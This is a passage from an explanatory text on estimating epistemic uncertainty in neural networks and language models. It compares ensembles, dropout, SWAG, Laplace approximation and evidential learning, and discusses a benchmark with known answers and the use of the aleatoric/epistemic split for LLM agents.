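Every ensemble member needs its own training run, so ensembles of networks often have only five or ten members, which is very few for estimating a variance at each input. Wizgall and colleagues note that with ten draws, chance alone limits the rank correlation between estimated and true variances to roughly 0.7. With 128 draws, the limit is about 0.97.

For the largest language models, even a second training run may cost too much. A cheaper option is to train one model most of the way and finish several copies separately, but the copies share any errors from the common part of the training. Suppose differences between pretraining runs would add a variance of 6 to a prediction, and differences in later training a variance of 2. Among copies of one pretrained model, the predictions then have a variance of only 2. Averaging ten copies lowers the variance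 of the prediction from 8 to 6.2, whereas averaging ten separately pretrained models would lower it to 0.8.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small language models that predict text one character at a time. The ensemble members shared part of their training and then continued with the data in different orders. Members that branched later disagreed less, and the decline followed a power law. The same limitation should apply to LoRA ensembles, which train small sets of extra weights on top of one pretrained model, and to methods that estimate uncertainty from the last stretch of a single training run.

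### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that refits of larger networks disagreed less, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the width of the layers and the number of training images. On MNIST, disagreement fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. The larger networks were if anything more accurate, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

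One explanation starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Averaging over seeds cancels most of their effect, so with enough members, ensembles trained on the same data stop disagreeing. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of between one and twelve and compared the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, and their disagreement was a slightly worse signal for recognising those images.

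Kirsch suggests that a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Dropout illustrates how this could work. Suppose it switches off each unit with probability one half and doubles the output of the rest. If two units contribute 5 minutes each to a prediction of 10, the possible results are 0, 10, 10 and 20, with a variance of 50. If a hundred units contribute 0.1 minutes each, the variance is only 1, although the average prediction and the data are the same.

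To look for the hidden ensemble, Kirsch trained ten masks on one wide digit classifier, each keeping a different part of its weights. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble, but some of this disagreement came from the method, because Kirsch trained the masks to be as different as possible. The original network's entropy was also better at spotting unfamiliar images than the extracted ensemble was. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiments fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

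Even in infinitely wide networks, the starting weights can affect predictions away from the training inputs, which is why Huang and colleagues need an auxiliary network to cancel their effect. Kirsch cites the theory of these networks as possible support and writes that every random start leads to the same function in this limit, but the theory helps less than that suggests.

When wide networks trained from different seeds disagree little, the variance between seeds may really be small. But that variance is only part of epistemic uncertainty, which also includes training-sample variability and bias.

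Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much ensembles miss in language models. They compared three losses, where the floor is the loss of a perfect predictor, which comes entirely from noise:

average member's loss − floor = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − floor)

For well-calibrated models, the left side is the epistemic uncertainty of an average member. The first bracket is the part that disagreement between members measures, and the second is the part it misses. If the members' average loss is 0.50, the ensemble's loss is 0.48 and the floor is 0.32, disagreement measures only 0.02 of the 0.18 of epistemic uncertainty, or about a ninth.

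Across several families of public language models and the study's own small ones, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered disagreement by 17% to 37%, according to the fitted curves. The reducible error that disagreement misses fell faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but it covers a growing share of their reducible error. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, which the study estimates at 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text.

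This is consistent with the finding of Christensen and colleagues that disagreement made up a smaller share of total uncertainty as image classifiers grew. Total uncertainty includes the noise, and the noise in a text stays the same however large the model is. Disagreement can therefore become a smaller part of the total while becoming a larger part of the epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues also found that adding ensemble members raised disagreement's share and improved the detection of unfamiliar classes.

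### Agreement far from the training data

Training pushes the members' predictions towards the recorded outcomes at the training inputs. Far from those inputs, the data don't push them towards the truth or towards different answers. For a case in which more data from the same source cannot help, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, the same as when probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally plausible. The ensemble's estimate was 0.33 bits after 10 training steps and 0.0005 bits after 30,000. An analyst who saw only the last number would conclude that the networks had learned the answer.

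A network can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar, because the internal features that its early layers compute may be nearly the same for that input as for an unrelated training case. Later layers then can't tell the two apart. Wizgall and colleagues checked how well the features preserved the distances between nearby inputs, and deeper networks did worse for all eight methods they examined.

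In Fellaji and Pennerath's CIFAR-10 experiments, disagreement was sometimes lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. This happened with large networks trained on few images and with small networks trained on many. In both cases, using disagreement to pick out the unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing.

### Methods that train only one network

Several popular methods estimate uncertainty from a single training run instead of training an ensemble. They differ mainly in what they allow to vary. The table describes the versions that Wizgall and colleagues used, with two ensembles for comparison.

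| Method | What varies between predictions | What stays fixed | Training runs | Predictions per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | The training data | 10 | 10 |
| Bagged ensemble | The same, plus each member's subsample | The original sample | 10 | 10 |
| Dropout | Which units are active | The trained weights | 1 | 128 |
| SWAG | All weights, by about as much as they moved late in training | Everything the run settled earlier | 1, then continued | 128 |
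| Last-layer Laplace | The last-layer weights for the mean | All earlier layers and the noise output | 1 | 256 |
| Evidential learning | Nothing | Everything | 1 | 1 |

None of the last four methods shows what another seed or another training sample would have produced. The Laplace approximation comes closest to ordinary statistics. Suppose the last layer multiplies a single feature by a weight, a hundred training rides all have a feature value of 1, and the noise variance is 25. The data contribute 100/25 = 4 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the weight. If the prior contributes 1, the weight's variance is 1/5 = 0.2, close to the 0.25 for an average of a hundred rides. A new ride with a feature value of 3 gets an epistemic variance of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. But if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar ride a feature value of 1, its epistemic variance is 0.2, the same as for the training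 rides.

#### Problems with evidential learning

In evidential learning, the network predicts its own uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, it outputs a distribution over the probability of "yes", and a wide distribution is supposed to mean that the network has little information about that probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show why training doesn't encourage accurate estimates of this uncertainty. Several such methods minimise the average loss over the predicted distribution. For a fair coin, a distribution that puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.78 per toss, while one that puts all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore favours a distribution with no spread, which indicates certainty about the probability, whether the network has seen ten tosses or ten thousand.

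The underlying difficulty is that data contain outcomes, not probabilities. An ordinary classifier can learn the probability of heads from many tosses, but nobody can observe how uncertain a learner should be about that probability. Penalizing departures from a prior distribution, as in Bayesian statistics, prevents the collapse to certainty. The reported uncertainty then depends on the prior, and Bengs and colleagues warn that in most methods such settings make the amount of epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

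In the version for numerical outcomes, the data also cannot determine how the total variance divides into noise and epistemic uncertainty. The network outputs four numbers, including one called ν, and the estimated epistemic part is the noise part divided by ν. If the total variance is 6, then ν = 2 gives 4 for noise and 2 for epistemic uncertainty, while ν = 0.5 gives 2 and 4. With the other numbers adjusted to match, both settings predict exactly the same distribution of outcomes, so they fit the data equally well. The split then depends on the usual extra penalty, which pushes ν down where the noise is high and so moves noise into the epistemic estimate. In the experiments of Wizgall and colleagues, one evidential method based on decision trees ranked the inputs almost identically by its two estimates, with a correlation of 1.00.

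### Ways to check an estimate

As with conformal intervals, coverage on held-out data can test the total uncertainty but not the split between aleatoric and epistemic. Good calibration doesn't show that the split is right either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always assigns each word or word fragment its overall frequency as a probability. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, although it has learned nothing from the context.

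The analyst can also retrain on growing portions of the data. The noise estimate should then stay level while the disagreement falls, roughly in proportion to 1/*n* under the assumptions of Jain and Bates. Real networks often behave differently:

- An ensemble of ten 18-layer networks in the experiments of Fellaji and Pennerath behaved as expected from about a thousand CIFAR-10 images upwards. Below that, disagreement rose with more images, and it no longer separated right predictions from wrong ones.
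- In the character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement changed little once there were more than 25 bytes of training text per parameter. This is what one would expect if it came mostly from the seed.

A rise can be correct, because the true epistemic uncertainty can also grow for a while. In one of Young's examples, it rises until about 12 observations and then declines. This can happen when two explanations agree about a new case before any data arrive, make different predictions after a few observations, and become distinguishable only later.

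Simulated data allow the most direct check, since whoever generates the outcomes knows both the noise and the true relation.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall and colleagues first had to decide what to count as the correct epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that, given the commuter's diary, the plausible values for the true average duration have a mean of 30 minutes and a variance of 4. A model that predicts 33 minutes has an expected squared error of 4 + 3² = 13 on top of the noise. They call this the posterior excess risk and use it as their main target. It includes a penalty for the prediction's distance from the mean, which the variance alone would miss. It also doesn't reward a lucky prediction, since the model's actual excess error would be zero if the true average happened to be 33, but the commuter could not have known that.

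They built the tasks from 13 real data sets, on subjects such as wine, concrete and bicycle rentals, with between 4 and 21 inputs. They kept the inputs and generated new outcomes in three steps:

1. Draw a true relation at random from one of three known families: Gaussian processes (random functions in which nearby inputs usually have similar values), sums of 200 decision trees, and small neural networks.
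2. Add noise in one of four patterns, such as constant noise or noise that jumps at a boundary.
3. Choose between 336 and 4,771 training cases, either from the whole range of inputs or with none from the outermost fifth.

The combinations give 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with ten seeds. Because they knew the family that produced each relation, they could compute which relations remained plausible given the training data. As a check, the central 90% of these plausible values contained the truth 90% of the time.

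They then compared 17 methods by how well each ranked the test cases. The rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise, so noise was easier to rank. All 17 methods tracked the spread of plausible values more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they tended to miss the error from predictions centred on the wrong value.

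Two methods did best on both parts of the uncertainty: a Gaussian process with a second process for the noise, and a neural network whose last layer imitates a Gaussian process and whose earlier layers are limited in how much they can stretch distances. An evidential network and a network trained to predict its own errors did worst. The ranking changed little across noise patterns and types of training sample. It changed somewhat more across families of true relations, partly because methods did better when the true relation came from a family like their own.

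Plain and bagged ensembles of ten networks ranked in the middle. Part of the gap may be due to their size, since ten draws impose a limit of about 0.7. Their noise and disagreement estimates were not badly entangled, with a correlation of 0.36 for the plain ensemble and 0.35 for the bagged one. Some correlation is correct, because a model also learns less about the true relation in noisy regions. The true correlation was 0.42 if epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible values, and 0.26 under the main definition.

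Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, helped four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, raising their rank correlation with the main target by about 0.10. It did not help plain ensembles or dropout, perhaps because their estimates come from disagreement between predictions, and it made bagged ensembles slightly worse.

The benchmark covers only numerical outcomes, small tables of data and three families of relations. It tests rankings, so a method could score well even if its estimates were ten times too small and therefore useless for building intervals.

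### Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a test

Most researchers have no such ground truth, so they often test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues examined this test by training all the methods on white wines, then evaluating them on a mix of red wines and new white ones. At first the test seemed reasonable. The plain ensemble had an AUROC of 0.968 and the bagged one 0.960, and the methods ranked in much the same order as in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of about 0.78.

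The task was too easy, however. Most red wines lie far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and distance from the training data, with no model, scored 0.982. The comparison was therefore repeated on red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, 134 of each on average. Distance alone then scored 0.54, close to guessing. The ensembles moved to the top, with 0.666 for the plain one and 0.639 for the bagged one, while the benchmark's two best methods fell to 0.53 and 0.55. The rank correlation with the benchmark dropped to about 0.28.

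The ranking changed because the selected red wines had unusual combinations of properties, with much less sulphur dioxide than the white wines and higher pH and acidity. When the true relations came from a Gaussian process, the true variance was 1.36 times as high for these red wines as for the white ones. The plain ensemble's disagreement rose by a factor of 1.49 and the bagged ensemble's by 1.30, but the estimates of the benchmark's two winners hardly rose or even fell. Among white wines, however, the winners followed the true variance far more closely than the ensembles did.

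The true variance separated the selected wines with an AUROC of 0.643, whereas a classifier trained on labelled red and white wines reached 0.954. A method with perfect epistemic uncertainty would therefore do poorly on this test, and one that did much better would be detecting something other than epistemic uncertainty. The result comes from one pair of data sets and a small selection of wines, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general rule. Still, a detector built to find unfamiliar inputs may be better for that purpose.

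### Whether the split suits language models

Researchers disagree about whether separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful at all for language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that it may be. Better training data or suitable examples in the prompt can reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty but not its aleatoric uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, should respond differently to each. It should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but if it is missing a fact, it should look the fact up or hand the question over.

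*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that sorting all uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic creates conflicts and helps little with future agents. It recommends studying underspecified requests, learning through interaction, and better ways to express uncertainty in the output.

A question such as "When does the next bus leave?" shows the conflict. If the user doesn't name a stop, the stop is something like noise for a model that must answer at once, because no amount of training would reveal it. A model that can ask which stop the user means can remove the uncertainty in one turn. Measuring rainfall likewise reduced the noise in the bus diary, but in a conversation the available inputs change with every message.

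*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists at least three sources of uncertainty in agents that don't fit neatly into the aleatoric or epistemic category, and notes that agents can pass uncertainty on to one another. A noisy reading from a tool counts as aleatoric when it arrives, but an agent that can take more readings may be able to average the noise away. The paper also discusses the argument that even two numbers may not be enough for an agent, but treats it as a position because none of the agent systems it surveyed uses the proposed design.

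The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seems most defensible for a single, fixed prompt, but it is still hard to measure there, as the weak results of Grünefeld and colleagues suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' loss comparison works for the next piece of text, where the noise includes the writer's free choice of words. Two models may disagree about the next word but agree about the fact, and when they agree on the word, they may share the same mistake.
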